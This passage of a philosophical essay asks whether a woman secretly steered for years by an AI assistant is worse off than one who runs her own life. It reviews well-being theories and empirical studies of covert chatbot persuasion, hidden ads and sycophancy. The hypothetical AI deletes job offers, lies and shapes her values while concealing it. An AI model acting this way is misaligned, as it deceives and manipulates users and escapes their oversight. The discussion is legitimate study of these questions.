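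He combined these ideas in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996) by identifying well-being with authentic happiness. By happiness he meant satisfaction with the conditions of one's life. Hawkins's *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* explains that this satisfaction consists of a judgement that one's life measures up to one's own standards and a feeling of fulfilment. Mara has both, but for Sumner her happiness is authentic only if it is informed and autonomous. *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?* (Petersen 2008) says that Sumner treats these conditions as necessary for anyone capable of meeting them. Animals and small children can do well just by enjoying their lives.

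### If Mara learned the truth

For Sumner, Mara is well enough informed if learning more about the parts of her life that clearly matter to her wouldn't change how she assesses her life. She doesn't need to know who picked her lunches unless she cares about that.

Suppose she learns about the deleted job offers, the lie about the law school and the two years of well-timed praise. If she decides that she has been living out someone else's plan, her contentment was not well-being. But she might say that it has been a good life all the same. Sumner allows for this reaction in the case of the deceived businessman, who could learn that his family was faithless and still say that his life had been great. Sumner thinks there is no right answer about how people should react.

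Mara could also react somewhere in between, lowering her rating of her life from 9 out of 10 to 6. She may feel differently about her life than about the AI. A woman who learns that her parents tricked her into meeting her husband may be furious with them and delighted with the marriage. Sumner's test concerns Mara's view of her own life, so she can condemn the steering and still pass.

Petersen also gives a stricter version of the information condition, on which happiness counts only if it isn't based on false beliefs. Mara's pride in having chosen her own career would then not count, whatever she said after reading the record. The stricter version is simpler to apply, but Sumner wanted the person herself to decide how much her mistakes matter, and this version removes that choice.

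On the more permissive version, the result may depend on when we ask her. Petersen imagines someone who learns about a past deception and concludes that those years went badly, but whose values change as he ages, so that he later decides they went well. He is equally well informed both times, and Sumner doesn't say which assessment has authority. Mara never learns the truth, so even if she would condemn her life at forty and approve of it at sixty, both reactions are hypothetical and we can't settle the matter by taking her most recent view.

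She might also prefer not to see the record. Petersen suspects that people would be slower to deny the businessman's well-being if he had wanted to avoid facts that could spoil his happiness. If a theory is based on respect for a person's own concerns, there is some reason to respect this preference too. Yet under Sumner's test, the assessment of her life depends on how she would react to the facts she wanted to avoid.

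The information condition also has trouble with unhappiness. In another of Petersen's examples, a stranger holds a toy gun to your head and counts to ten. You think the gun is real, and you have never felt worse. You would not have been miserable if you had known the truth, so on Sumner's theory your terror fails the condition and doesn't straightforwardly count as a bad moment in your life, which is hard to accept. Mathison likewise concludes that the two conditions may be plausible for well-being but not for its opposite. Truth-adjusted hedonism has a milder version of the problem if it discounts false displeasures as well as false pleasures, because it would then count the terror as half as bad.

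Sumner could soften his theory by letting inauthentic happiness count for something, and Petersen gives him a reason to. In Petersen's example, you have time to visit only one of two dying acquaintances, neither of whom you like. The first would be very happy, because he would think you had come out of affection. The second knows why you would be there and would enjoy the visit a little. Sumner believed that well-being is all that matters morally, so if the first man's happiness adds nothing to his well-being, you should consider only the second acquaintance. Letting that happiness count for something avoids this result, but then information and autonomy are no longer necessary for well-being, and Sumner's theory becomes lenient like Feldman's.

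### Whether her approval would be her own

If Mara reads the record and doesn't mind, her happiness is informed on the permissive version, but it may not be autonomous. Sumner added the autonomy condition for people such as the hopeless beggar and the dominated housewife, who may be satisfied because exploitation or indoctrination has lowered their standards. More information wouldn't help them. Sumner thinks they lack the opportunity to form their own values.

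He didn't settle what autonomy requires. Hawkins takes him to need something like Christman's test of whether a person would reject a desire after reflecting on how she acquired it. On that interpretation, the autonomy condition also depends on how Mara would react, and her shrug satisfies it too, provided that she can still reflect properly. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* describes a condition that depends instead on the person's history. She must have come to endorse her life in the normal way, without manipulation. If the AI gave Mara the standards by which she judges her life, her satisfaction fails this condition whether or not she shrugs.

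The choice between these interpretations matters most when the AI has altered her desires. If it only deleted job offers, she judges the record by her own standards, and her approval is hard to dismiss. But if it spent two years teaching her to value a settled life, it also shaped the standards she uses to judge the record.

Hawkins doubts that any condition about the origins of people's values will be enough. She discusses Quoyle, from Annie Proulx's novel *The Shipping News*, who grew up unloved and full of self-loathing. His wife insults him, steals from him and disappears for weeks with other men. He knows all this and still adores her. Hawkins thinks that problems like his have psychological roots deeper than values learned from society. If Mara had always felt that she deserved little, an AI could exploit that weakness by keeping her from expecting more, without giving her any new values.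 Even after reading the record, she might be grateful that anyone had taken the trouble.

Bognar (2010) argues in *Authentic Happiness* that Sumner's description of his conditions commits him to an extreme rather than a moderate subjectivism. This might be a problem in Mara's case. If both conditions depend only on how she would react, nothing outside her own outlook can show that the steering made her life worse, even if the AI produced much of that outlook.

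### Satisfaction with life as a desire about the whole

Philosophers usually treat life-satisfaction theories such as Sumner's as distinct from desire theories. Plant thinks life-satisfaction theories are the same as Parfit's global desire theory, which counts only desires about one's life as a whole. He asks how anyone could judge the way her life is going overall except by comparing it with how she wants it to go.

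Daniel Haybron distinguishes life satisfaction, which is a state of mind, from the satisfaction of a desire, which is a state of the world. If you want there to be cheese on the moon and someone secretly puts some there, your desire is satisfied, but you are no more satisfied than before. Plant rejects this distinction, replying that desire theories and life satisfaction theories each come in both forms. Heathwood's subjective theory counts a desire as satisfied when the person believes she has what she wants, and Sumner's information condition makes facts outside the mind relevant to life satisfaction.

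If Plant is right, Mara's reaction to the record is evidence of what she wanted from her life all along. Horror would suggest that her picture of a good life included running it herself, and indifference would suggest that it didn't. But this evidence is imperfect, because reading the record could also change what she wants. She has put twenty years into her job and her relationship, and people often come to accept what they can no longer change.

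Plant's main objection to such theories is that they make well-being too easy to get. If a person decides how well her life is going, she can decide that it is going as well as possible for any reason she likes, such as that Paris is the capital of France. The information condition doesn't exclude this reason, because it is true. Plant reports that he has judged his own life to be going maximally well, as an easy precaution in case the theory is true. An AI could teach Mara to do the same. If it manipulated her into making the judgment, a strict autonomy condition would disqualify the result. But if it merely explained the idea and she chose to adopt it, her well-being would, on such a theory, be as high as anyone's.

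Raibley's *Well-Being and the Priority of Values* (2010) adds that some people rarely or never take stock of their lives, and that those who do can be mistaken. He proposes that a person does well to the extent that she realises her own values through lasting abilities rather than luck. By this standard, Mara does well in the classroom, where her results come from her skill. She does less well in job applications that succeed only because the AI removes her rivals. If she values running her own life, she fails to realise that value, however satisfied she is.

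### Enjoying what is worthwhile

Parfit's composite view adds the condition that what a person enjoys or wants must be worthwhile. He suggested that theories based only on a person's attitudes and theories based only on a list of goods may each be half right. Raibley counts Parfit, Raz and several others as hybrid theorists.

Mara does well on this view because she loves teaching children, which is worthwhile, and she and her partner really love each other. If the AI had instead steered her into spending every evening tapping coloured shapes on a screen, and she enjoyed this as much as she enjoys teaching, then on a strict hybrid theory that enjoyment would add nothing to her well-being. Fanciullo describes a more lenient theory called objective hedonism, on which the worth of what a person enjoys affects how much the enjoyment benefits her. If tapping shapes has a tenth of the worth of teaching,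 50 units of pleasure in it add only 5 to her well-being.

On a hybrid theory, then, the AI's steering is a problem only because of what it steers people toward. Nell's evenings would be worth just as little if she had taken up the same game without the AI's influence.

A hybrid theorist can change this result by adding autonomy to the theory. They could count it as one worthwhile thing among several, so that Mara misses one benefit but her teaching and love keep their full value. Or they could require it for every benefit, so that nothing the AI led Mara to enjoy is good for her. The second option would make twenty years of mutual love worthless to her because of who booked an evening course, so the first is much more plausible.

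Mathison argues that hybrid theories give an implausible account of what is bad for people. If what is bad for a person simply mirrored what is good for her, she would be badly off only when she suffered from something that was bad in its own right. The misery of a child who hated her excellent piano lessons would then not be bad for her.

### Approval that someone else has produced

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin held that nothing makes a person's life better unless she endorses it. This would count against forcing people to live well, because a man the state forces to pray gains nothing from prayers he thinks pointless. But a state could also try to produce the endorsement, so Dworkin required it to be genuine, which excludes endorsement that comes from hypnosis, brainwashing or fear. In his view, a change that someone comes to approve of still doesn't improve her life if the means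 used to produce it reduced her ability to reflect on its merits.

Some of the AI's methods meet this requirement more clearly than others. It booked Mara onto the evening course but left her free to think about the man she met there, so her endorsement of the relationship seems genuine. Two years of selected music and calculated praise are more doubtful, because they may have weakened her ability to consider whether she still wanted to travel, though they may only have changed her conclusion.

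T. M. Wilkinson and other philosophers reject Dworkin's constraint. One difficulty is that requiring endorsement is appealing largely because of the resonance constraint, which manipulated endorsement can satisfy. Teaching appeals to Mara, for example, whatever made her love it. To exclude her endorsement, Dworkin needs a further reason, and the obvious one is that people should govern their own lives. But someone who accepts that reason could count autonomy directly as a good, without denying that Mara's happy hours in the classroom benefit her.

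### Whether a person who would approve loses anything

The theories differ most clearly over a woman who would approve of having been steered if she read the whole record. In the table, the AI has altered some of her desires, and she can reflect on what it did.

| Theory | Does she lose anything if she would approve? |
|---|---|
| Truth-adjusted hedonism | Yes, 20 units, because her beliefs are still false |
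| Pallies's view | She misses a good if independence pleases her, but the steering isn't bad for her if she wouldn't mind it |
| Sumner, if both conditions depend on her reaction | No |
| Sumner, if autonomy depends on history | Yes, wherever the AI shaped her standards |
| Global desire theory | Not if her approval shows what she wanted all along |
| Parfit's hybrid, with autonomy left out | No, provided that what she enjoys is worthwhile |
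| Parfit's hybrid, with autonomy as one good | Yes, if she wants or enjoys running her own life |
| Dworkin's constraint | Yes, if the AI weakened her ability to reflect when it changed her |

People can also approve of what steering gave them without approving of being steered. Suppose someone asks Mara, after she has finished reading, whether the AI should carry on. If she says yes, she seems not to mind being steered. But she might say that she wouldn't change a day of the last twenty years and that she wants the AI switched off by the morning. In that case, she approves of the results but still wants to run her own life.

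## Whether a person can be harmed by what she never feels

In the original story, Mara never reads the record. Nobody switches the AI off, and she dies at ninety as content as Nell. Every theory that rates her life below Nell's does so because of something she never felt. Hedonists deny that something a person never feels can make her worse off.

### Three claims about experience

Hedonists rely on the experience requirement, the claim that two lives that feel the same have the same level of well-being. This claim is easy to confuse with two others.

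Experientialism, as Hawkins (2016) calls it in *The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement*, is the claim that only experiences are good or bad for people. Hawkins warns against confusing it with the experience requirement. Truth-adjusted hedonism, for example, counts only pleasure as good, but it violates the experience requirement by rating Mara's life at 80 and Nell's at 100 even though the two lives feel the same.

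The other claim is that nothing affects a person's well-being unless it enters her experience. Hawkins prefers to reserve the name "experience requirement" for this claim. If knowing about something is enough to bring it into a person's experience, the claim doesn't guarantee that Mara and Nell are equally well off. Under Forrester's awareness requirement, for example, only Nell gets the benefit of running her own life.

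Someone who rejects the experience requirement still has to say what Mara is missing. Hawkins distinguishes theories on which the facts of a person's life matter from theories on which it matters whether she knows them. She illustrates the difference with four versions of a life in which someone wants something. Applied to the wish for self-direction, they come out like this:

| | If only the facts count | If only knowing the facts counts |
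|---|---|---|
| Runs her own life and knows it (Nell) | better | better |
| Runs her own life but never knows it | better | worse |
| Is steered and finds out | worse | better |
| Is steered and never finds out (Mara) | worse | worse |

Mara does badly whether a theory counts only the facts or only knowledge, but the two kinds of theory differ on whether learning the truth would benefit her. If only the facts count, it does nothing for her in itself, because she has still been steered. If only knowledge counts, it benefits her in one way, however much it upsets her. Hawkins points out that a theory can also count both.

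### Undiscovered betrayal

In his essay *Death* (1970), Thomas Nagel argues that a man suffers a misfortune if his friends betray him, ridicule him behind his back and despise him while treating him politely, even if he never finds out. This contradicts the common saying that what you don't know can't hurt you. Nagel thinks that discovering a betrayal makes us unhappy because betrayal is already bad.

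Kultgen (2022), in *Posthumous Repugnancy*, discusses Nagel's case alongside one from Joel Feinberg, in which someone spreads a libel about Feinberg among people whose good opinion he wants. Feinberg thinks this injures him even if he never hears of it. Kultgen points out that being unaware of a libel differs from being unaffected by it. Feinberg might notice that he gets fewer invitations without knowing why. The case counts against the experience requirement only if the libel makes no difference to how his life feels. Steering changed Mara's experiences too, so the comparison here is with Nell rather than the life Mara would otherwise have led.

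Shelly Kagan describes a businessman who is happy but deceived about his wife, his friends and his accomplishments. Many people think this man's life has gone badly for him.

Nagel's explanation of why discovery hurts doesn't establish that a person can be harmed by what she never feels. A woman who learns that her favourite charity stole from the orphans it was meant to feed may be miserable for months, but the theft she is upset about was bad for the orphans rather than for her. Similarly, a hedonist can say that the businessman's friends wronged him, and that he would be right to feel wronged if he found out, but that they didn't make him worse off. Nagel needs the further claim that the man would be upset about a misfortune of his own, which seems natural but is the point in dispute.

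Lin (2016), in *How To Use the Experience Machine*, recommends comparing lives that feel identical instead of asking whether we would plug into Nozick's machine. Hawkins explains why our answer to that question may not show what we think is good for us. She wouldn't plug in, because she would never find out what happened to the people she loves, and she would want to know even if knowing did her no good. People also tend to prefer keeping what they already have. These motives matter much less when we compare two finished lives, since nobody has to give anything up. Lin thinks the comparison gives us some reason, but not a decisive one, to reject hedonism.

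Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, objects that such comparisons have a "Freebie Problem", because they make it irrational to choose one of the two options. Nell's life has all the pleasure of Mara's and self-direction too. Suppose each life contains 100 units of pleasure. Someone who is 95% sure of hedonism, and sees a 5% chance that self-direction is worth another 10 units, should value Mara's life at 100 and Nell's at 100.5, so a person can prefer Nell's life while being almost certain that hedonism is true.

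One way to deal with this is to give Nell, who directs her own life, less pleasure than Mara. If Nell had only 95 units, the near-hedonist would value her life at 95.5 and prefer Mara's. Readers who still think Nell is better off really do disagree with hedonism, while those who switch to Mara have learned that they value self-direction at less than 5 units.

### A worse life or a worse-off person

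In *Me and My Life* (1994), Kagan distinguished a person from that person's life. He held that a person is a body and a mind, so something can benefit or harm him only by affecting one of these. His life also includes his marriage, his reputation and what became of his business. The deception could therefore make the businessman's life worse while leaving him as well off as if everyone had loved him. On this view, Nell has a better life than Mara but is no better off.

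Kagan had earlier said that an ultimate benefit to a person must involve her intrinsic properties, roughly those she has regardless of what is going on elsewhere. Being in pain is one such property, unlike being married. He found the requirement hard to doubt but admitted he had no argument for it. Someone who thinks a secret betrayal can harm a man is unlikely to accept it.

The distinction also seems artificial when we think about people we care for. A mother would want, for her daughter's sake, that her daughter's husband love his wife and not merely act as if he did, even if the daughter could never tell the difference. If Kagan says that his love benefits only the daughter's life and not the daughter herself, it is hard to see why the mother should want it for her daughter's sake.

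Christopher Belshaw similarly argues that an event harms someone only if it brings about an adverse intrinsic change in her or prevents her from enjoying a beneficial one. A change in her relations to other things isn't enough. When a sailor's wife dies at home, he becomes a widower at once, but nothing in him changes until the news arrives. Belshaw therefore denies that undiscovered betrayal or slander harms anyone.

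On Belshaw's account, the AI may still have harmed Mara, because some kinds of steering change her intrinsically. For example, she used to want to travel and now she wants to teach. If that change was adverse, it harmed her whether or not she felt any loss, although it is hard to say why it was adverse if she enjoys her new life as much as she would have enjoyed the old one. When the AI deletes a job offer, nothing in Mara changes, so on this account the deletion harms her only if it keeps her from a beneficial change, such as the pleasure of a job she would have liked more.

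### The argument from death

Bramble appeals to the intuition that an unfelt event doesn't "touch" a person, and also offers an argument for people who don't share it. If something could harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after her death. But nothing can harm or benefit anyone after death, so nothing can harm her without affecting her experiences.

Bramble supports the claim about death with the examples of Vincent van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, who led unhappy lives and whose work became enormously famous after they died. If later events could benefit the dead, we would have to say that their lives weren't so unfortunate after all, but Bramble thinks they plainly were. Kultgen is sympathetic but notes that a critic could say van Gogh mainly wanted success while he was alive, so his later fame didn't give him what he wanted.

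Kultgen's own example avoids this problem. Rosa has a wonderful life and dies contented at a hundred. Her one desire about the future, a weak one, was that people would say only good things about her after her death. Her neighbours then decide that she was the Antichrist and found a cult that insults her every day for thousands of years. If her life was worth 100 points and each insult takes away 0.01, her total falls below zero at the 10,001st. Kultgen finds it absurd that insults Rosa never heard could make her life not worth living, and concludes that posthumous harm is impossible.

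The same arithmetic is also a problem for the living. An AI that picks Mara's lunch every day for fifty years picks more than 18,000 lunches. If each one separately frustrated her wish for self-direction and lowered her score by 0.01, she would lose over 180 points, far more than the 16 she gets from love and work. A desire theorist can avoid this by counting the frustrated desire once, so that Mara's standard score stays at 10 however many lunches the AI picks. Kultgen rejects the corresponding reply about Rosa because he thinks some desires can be frustrated repeatedly.

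Bramble's argument has a more general weakness. He asks why it should matter whether a person is alive if she can be harmed without feeling it. For self-direction, it matters because only a living person can direct her life. Nell's self-direction ends when she dies, just as her pleasure does, but not because self-direction is a kind of experience. So an objective-list theorist can agree with Bramble that nothing benefits the dead and still think that Mara, while she is alive, lacks something Nell has.

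Van der Deijl argues for experientialism from a different starting point in *The Sentience Argument for Experientialism about Welfare*. He thinks a theory of well-being should also tell us which beings have well-being, and that this answer should fit with its account of what makes a life go well. Most philosophers believe that only beings capable of feeling can be well or badly off, so nothing is good or bad for a stone. If unfelt things can affect how well a life goes, it seems strange that a being must be able to feel to have well-being at all.

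Desire theorists can explain this if, like Heathwood, they count only desires that involve genuine attraction. Mara, unlike a stone, can find things attractive, and once she finds self-direction attractive, they can count its absence as bad for her whether or not she notices it. Objective-list theorists have a harder task because, although a stone can't have knowledge or friends either, it is less obvious that every being with knowledge must be able to feel.

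### A betrayal that nobody could discover

Nagel's betrayed man never finds out about the betrayal, but he could have. Some philosophers thought this might explain why we pity him, and that we therefore can't learn much from his case about death, which nobody experiences. John Martin Fischer answered them in 1997 by adding a character called White. The friends who betray the man fear discovery, so they arrange for White to watch over him and step in if anyone is about to give them away. Nobody slips, and White does nothing. Fischer thinks the friends have still harmed the man, even though he couldn't have found out. Mara's AI has the roles of both the friends and White, because it steers her and makes sure that she never learns of it.

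David Suits replied in 2001 by comparing betrayal with firing a gun incautiously. A shot isn't incautious once someone has taken every precaution, and he argued that, likewise, there is only an attempted betrayal once White is on duty. But "incautious" describes the risk that a shot creates, and betrayal doesn't seem to depend on risk in that way, because the man trusts his friends and they mock him whether or not White is standing by.

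Suits's argument is stronger when he asks what harm the friends have done. He recognises four possible harms: suffering, a risk of suffering, missing out on better experiences, and a risk of missing out on them. If the AI can't fail, only the last two could apply to Mara, and whether they do depends on how she would have fared without it. Suits would therefore judge her case much as a hedonist does.

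Fischer conceded in 2006 that firing a gun needn't harm anyone if there is no chance of hitting them, but maintained that betrayal harms by its nature. Ten years later he suggested that this is because people have an interest in their reputations even when they don't know what others are saying, but no comparable interest in shots that can't reach them. If people also have an interest in directing their own lives, Mara's case is similar. Fischer's suggestion won't persuade Suits, because a hedonist won't accept that people have such interests apart from their experiences. But White does show that anyone who still thinks the man is worse off can't be relying on the chance that he will find out.

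### Explaining the judgment away

Hedonists need to explain why so many people feel sorry for the businessman. Perhaps they pity him out of habit. Contempt usually shows eventually, and people who have learned to dread it may keep dreading it even in a story where it has no effects, much as a visitor to a zoo may flinch when a snake strikes at the glass. But the visitor will agree that he was never in danger, whereas many people still pity the businessman after someone reminds them that he never suffered. This suggests that habit doesn't fully explain their pity, though a habit of judgment might be harder to recognise than a flinch.

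Readers may also be imagining the moment when he finds out, because they know something he doesn't and find it hard to ignore. It may help to think of him after he has died happy. We can also imagine a version of Mara who would shrug if she read the record. If this Mara seems no worse off than Nell, a reader who pitied the original Mara may have been picturing her distress. But a desire theorist would also expect the reader to change their mind, because a woman who would shrug may never have wanted self-direction.

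A third explanation is that readers are angry with the deceivers and mistake the wrong for a harm. A case with no wrongdoer can test this. A composer finishes the symphony she has worked on for thirty years, posts the only copy to an orchestra and dies that night, sure that people will hear it. By then, lightning has set fire to the mail van and destroyed the score. If her life seems to have gone less well for her than if the score had arrived, anger at a wrongdoer can't be the reason.

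This test is harder to run on Mara. If a random software fault deleted the same job offers and showed her the same articles, nobody would be to blame. But nobody would be secretly directing her either, so she would have one of the things she wanted. A reader who feels less sorry for Mara in this case may be less angry, or may think she has lost less.

*Happiness and Ignorance* (Blog of the APA, 2018) raises a different doubt about judging people's well-being by facts they don't know. It argues that a deceived person's happiness is real and that only the beliefs behind it are false. Everyone who is happy is ignorant of something, such as what friends say about them in private or an illness that has no symptoms yet. If facts like these lower a person's well-being, they lower Nell's too. A critic of hedonism can accept that Nell may well be worse off than she thinks, since Mara could still be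 worse off than Nell. The critic can also agree that Mara's happiness is real, because the dispute is about whether happiness is enough for well-being.

### What other people judge

Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron tested whether ordinary speakers distinguish happiness from well-being. They told participants about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated him before and after learning of the deception. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that the ratings mostly followed his state of mind, whichever term the question used. But the deception affected ratings for "doing well" and "good life" more than ratings for "happy".

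If people accepted the experience requirement, the deception shouldn't have lowered their ratings of the man's well-being, as long as they believed that he felt the same throughout. Some may have doubted this because they suspected, as Bramble does about the businessman, that so much contempt was bound to show.

The drop in "good life" ratings is weaker evidence than it looks, because the phrase covers more than well-being. In *The Folk Concept of the Good Life*, Kneer and Haybron asked 283 people to compare pairs of contented characters, such as a slave owner and a doctor. Moral character had a large effect on judgments of who led a good life, about one standard deviation. Its effect on "happy" and "doing well" was less than half as large and came from roughly a quarter of participants. The deceived man's lower "good life" ratings might therefore reflect something other than his well-being.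 "Doing well" is a better guide to well-being, and the deception affected those ratings too.

Bronsteen and colleagues also tested desires. In their first study, 1,253 people each read one story about a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. The stories varied in how happy he was, whether he had wanted his career, and how successful he became. Participants then rated how well his life went for him on a scale from 1 to 7.

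| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Whether he had wanted this career | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |
| Success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |

All three made a difference, and happiness made the biggest. The middle row also bears on whether a frustrated desire is bad in itself or only a missed benefit. In the low version of the painter's story, Richard had wanted to be a professional athlete, and in the neutral version he had no real desire for any career. Across the three careers, people rated the two versions almost identically. They seem to have thought that Richard gained from getting what he wanted, but that he was no worse off wanting a different career than wanting none. This fits Kagan's doubts about whether frustration is bad in itself.

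The second study, with 1,128 participants, set happiness against getting what one wants and against success. In one story, Jenny enjoys teaching ballet in a small town but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another, she is a famous ballerina in Paris, as she wanted, but is miserable. Across all such stories, happy people who lacked what they wanted averaged 5.57, and unhappy people who had it averaged 3.71. Happy but unsuccessful people scored 5.02, and successful but unhappy people scored 3.89.

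Bronsteen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison may have been unfair, because the happy characters may have been happier than the successful ones were successful. A bigger limitation for Mara's case is that Jenny knows she isn't in Paris, so her story tests whether happiness can outweigh a disappointment, not whether an unnoticed frustration matters.

Professional philosophers seem to think differently. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey, 13% accepted hedonism, 19% a desire theory and 53% an objective-list theory, and respondents could accept more than one. But the philosophers were choosing between theories, while the other participants were rating people in stories. A philosopher might rate the happy Jenny higher and still reject hedonism, because hedonism says that *nothing* but pleasure counts. Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that philosophers may have overruled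 their first reactions after studying the arguments, or had different ones from the start.

Surveys can't show whether the experience requirement is true, since most people could be wrong about it. But they matter to philosophers who appeal to common sense. The deceived man's rating depended mostly on how he felt, which a philosopher has to explain if she says everybody can see how badly his life is going. But the deception also lowered his rating for "doing well", so a philosopher who says common sense supports the experience requirement has to explain that.

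None of these studies covered hidden steering by an AI, and the deceived man is an imperfect substitute for Mara. His family despises him, while her partner loves her, but nobody secretly chose his career. A closer test would be to describe Mara to one group and Nell to another, and ask each group how well the woman was doing. People who read about only one of the women couldn't prefer Nell just because she had everything Mara had and something extra.

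## How large the loss is, and whether satisfaction data can show it

In a survey, Mara would rate her life as highly as Nell rates hers. The company behind the AI could survey a million people like her and publish the results as proof that nobody had lost anything. Researchers have already produced this kind of approval on a small scale by steering people's opinions and choices of books.

### Approving of a steered choice

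Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to pick one from a catalogue of about 5,500. Some used a search page and others talked to a chatbot. One in five of the books they saw, selected at random, was sponsored. When the search page listed the sponsored books first, 22.4% of people picked one, hardly more than the 20% expected by chance. When a chatbot was told to promote them, 61.2% did. When it was also told to hide its intent, 40.7% still picked one, partly because it attached caveats and warnings to the other books. Mara's AI does something similar before the election, when it shows her only one candidate's failures.

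Only 14.6% of the secretive chatbot's users reported any bias, compared with 11.7% of those using the search page. The chatbot users' accuracy in naming the promoted books averaged 9.5%, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero.

They also seemed content with their books. On a five-point scale, they rated their confidence that the book suited them at 3.76 on average, compared with 3.85 for people who used the search page and 3.84 for people who used a chatbot that listed the sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. These differences could easily be due to chance. When the researchers offered a dollar in place of the book, the people the chatbot had secretly steered kept the book about as often as anyone else.

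But the steering changed only some people's choices, so an average could hide its effect on them. About 27 in 100 people picked a sponsored book with the neutral chatbot and about 41 in 100 with the secretive one, which suggests that secret persuasion changed about 14 in every 100 choices. If those 14 people had each been 0.6 points less confident, their group's average would have fallen by about 0.08, which is roughly the gap between the two groups. The people who were steered may therefore have been noticeably less sure of their books.

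Salvi and colleagues then ran something close to Sumner's test of informed happiness by telling people about the steering, naming the sponsored books and offering the dollar again. Of the roughly 154 people in the secretive chatbot's group who had kept their book, 24 now took the money. About five in six still kept it, though some may not have cared much either way with only a dollar at stake.

AI can influence opinions in a similar way. Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues had 2,582 people write short essays on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty, in a *Science Advances* study described in Dolan (2026), *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. For some of the writers, an AI suggested sentence endings that favoured one side. These writers ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's side on a five-point scale. Even those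 who accepted none of the suggestions moved towards it. Reading the same arguments as a plain list had less effect, so the information alone doesn't explain the shift. Most of the writers denied that the AI had influenced them, and about three-quarters called its suggestions reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Warning people in advance didn't reduce the effect.

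People may prefer the assistant that is steering them. Tang and Shin (2026), in *You probably wouldn't notice if an AI chatbot slipped ads*, gave 179 people everyday tasks to complete with one of three chatbots, two of which worked ads into their replies. The ads made the chatbot 3% to 4% worse at many tasks, but many users preferred the replies with ads and found them friendlier.

The experiments above were all short, and a longer one had much weaker results. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, some of them had a version that argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever the subject fitted the conversation. It moved their views by only 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth as much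 as a single openly persuasive conversation did. Four in ten never came across the arguments. The steering also affected people's ratings of the chatbot. They trusted it as much as others trusted the normal one, but they found it slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it.

Ratings can therefore pick up some covert steering, at least when people half notice it, but Mara notices nothing. Her AI also doesn't have to wait for teaching to come up, because it can delete a job offer or book her onto a course.

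### What approval follows

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, for ones that could lead users to form false beliefs, make value judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways that didn't fit their values. The most common severe risk, distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three got a thumbs-up more often than average.

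Some of the rated conversations showed signs that distortion had actually happened, not just that there was a risk of it. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings. Users whose actions or value judgements had become distorted gave ratings well below average, and many expressed regret. The likely explanation is that the second group had noticed something wrong, while the first group, like Mara, had not.

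But the comparison with Mara is loose. Nobody was secretly directing most of these users, who had usually asked for the verdicts and ready-made messages they received. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the high ratings may reflect a lasting human wish to defer. A thumbs-up also rates only one conversation. If a person enjoys an evening's advice about her marriage, that doesn't show that the marriage is good, and she may have a good life even if she follows poor advice about it.

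People sometimes give lower ratings to a more reliable assistant. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested several versions of the same AI model. When a user kept pressing for a wrong answer, a version told to put accuracy before agreement got 82% of questions right, compared with 60% for the unmodified version. But people who discussed policy questions with the accurate version rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified one. The study measured accuracy and satisfaction on different tasks, so nobody chose a wrong answer over a right one, and people may have disliked the accurate version's tone. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) likewise reports that participants rated the replies of a sycophantic AI, one that tends to agree with and flatter its users, about 9% higher in quality.

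Approval doesn't show that an assistant is misleading people either. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found in an experiment that AI advice on average made people more accurate on questions with a right answer and more confident in their choices. So someone who feels pleased and confident after using an AI may be better informed or badly misled.

How much a satisfaction survey reveals about Mara's well-being depends on the theory. For a hedonist, it is decent evidence about the only thing that matters, how she feels, although people can overlook some of their own discomfort. A desire theorist also needs to know what Mara wants and whether she has it, and can't learn either from her rating. An objective-list theorist who cares about autonomy needs to know what the AI did, which would be in the AI's records but not in her rating. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has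 to appear in what a chatbot writes, so independent auditors could look for it there. An auditor with access to Mara's assistant could find the two deleted job offers. In her story nobody ever looks, but regulators could require audits of real systems.

### Feeling autonomous

Psychologists have studied autonomy and well-being for decades, often using Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. According to the review *From happiness to meaning*, research across many cultures has found that people whose needs are met tend to have greater well-being. This might suggest that Mara is missing something important.

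But the review defines autonomy as a *sense* of acting by one's own will, and the questionnaires measure just that. One item, quoted in *Satisfied and Secured*, is "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake". A version adapted to the pandemic, in *The Relationship between Future Anxiety Due to COVID-19 and Vigilance*, also includes items on whether people feel that their decisions reflect what they really want and their choices express who they are. Mara and Nell would both give all of these items the top score of 5.

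*How perceptions of autonomy relate to beliefs about inequality and fairness* cites research in which people who were led to feel more autonomous reported higher well-being. If the feeling of autonomy is enough to produce this benefit, Mara already has it. An AI could strengthen that feeling by asking for her opinion more often, without changing what it planned to do.

The psychological research is still relevant to real autonomy. An employee with a domineering manager usually knows it, and the easiest way to make her feel in control is to give her some control. The research is a good reason to do that, but we can't use it to learn what happens when people's sense of control doesn't match the control they have.

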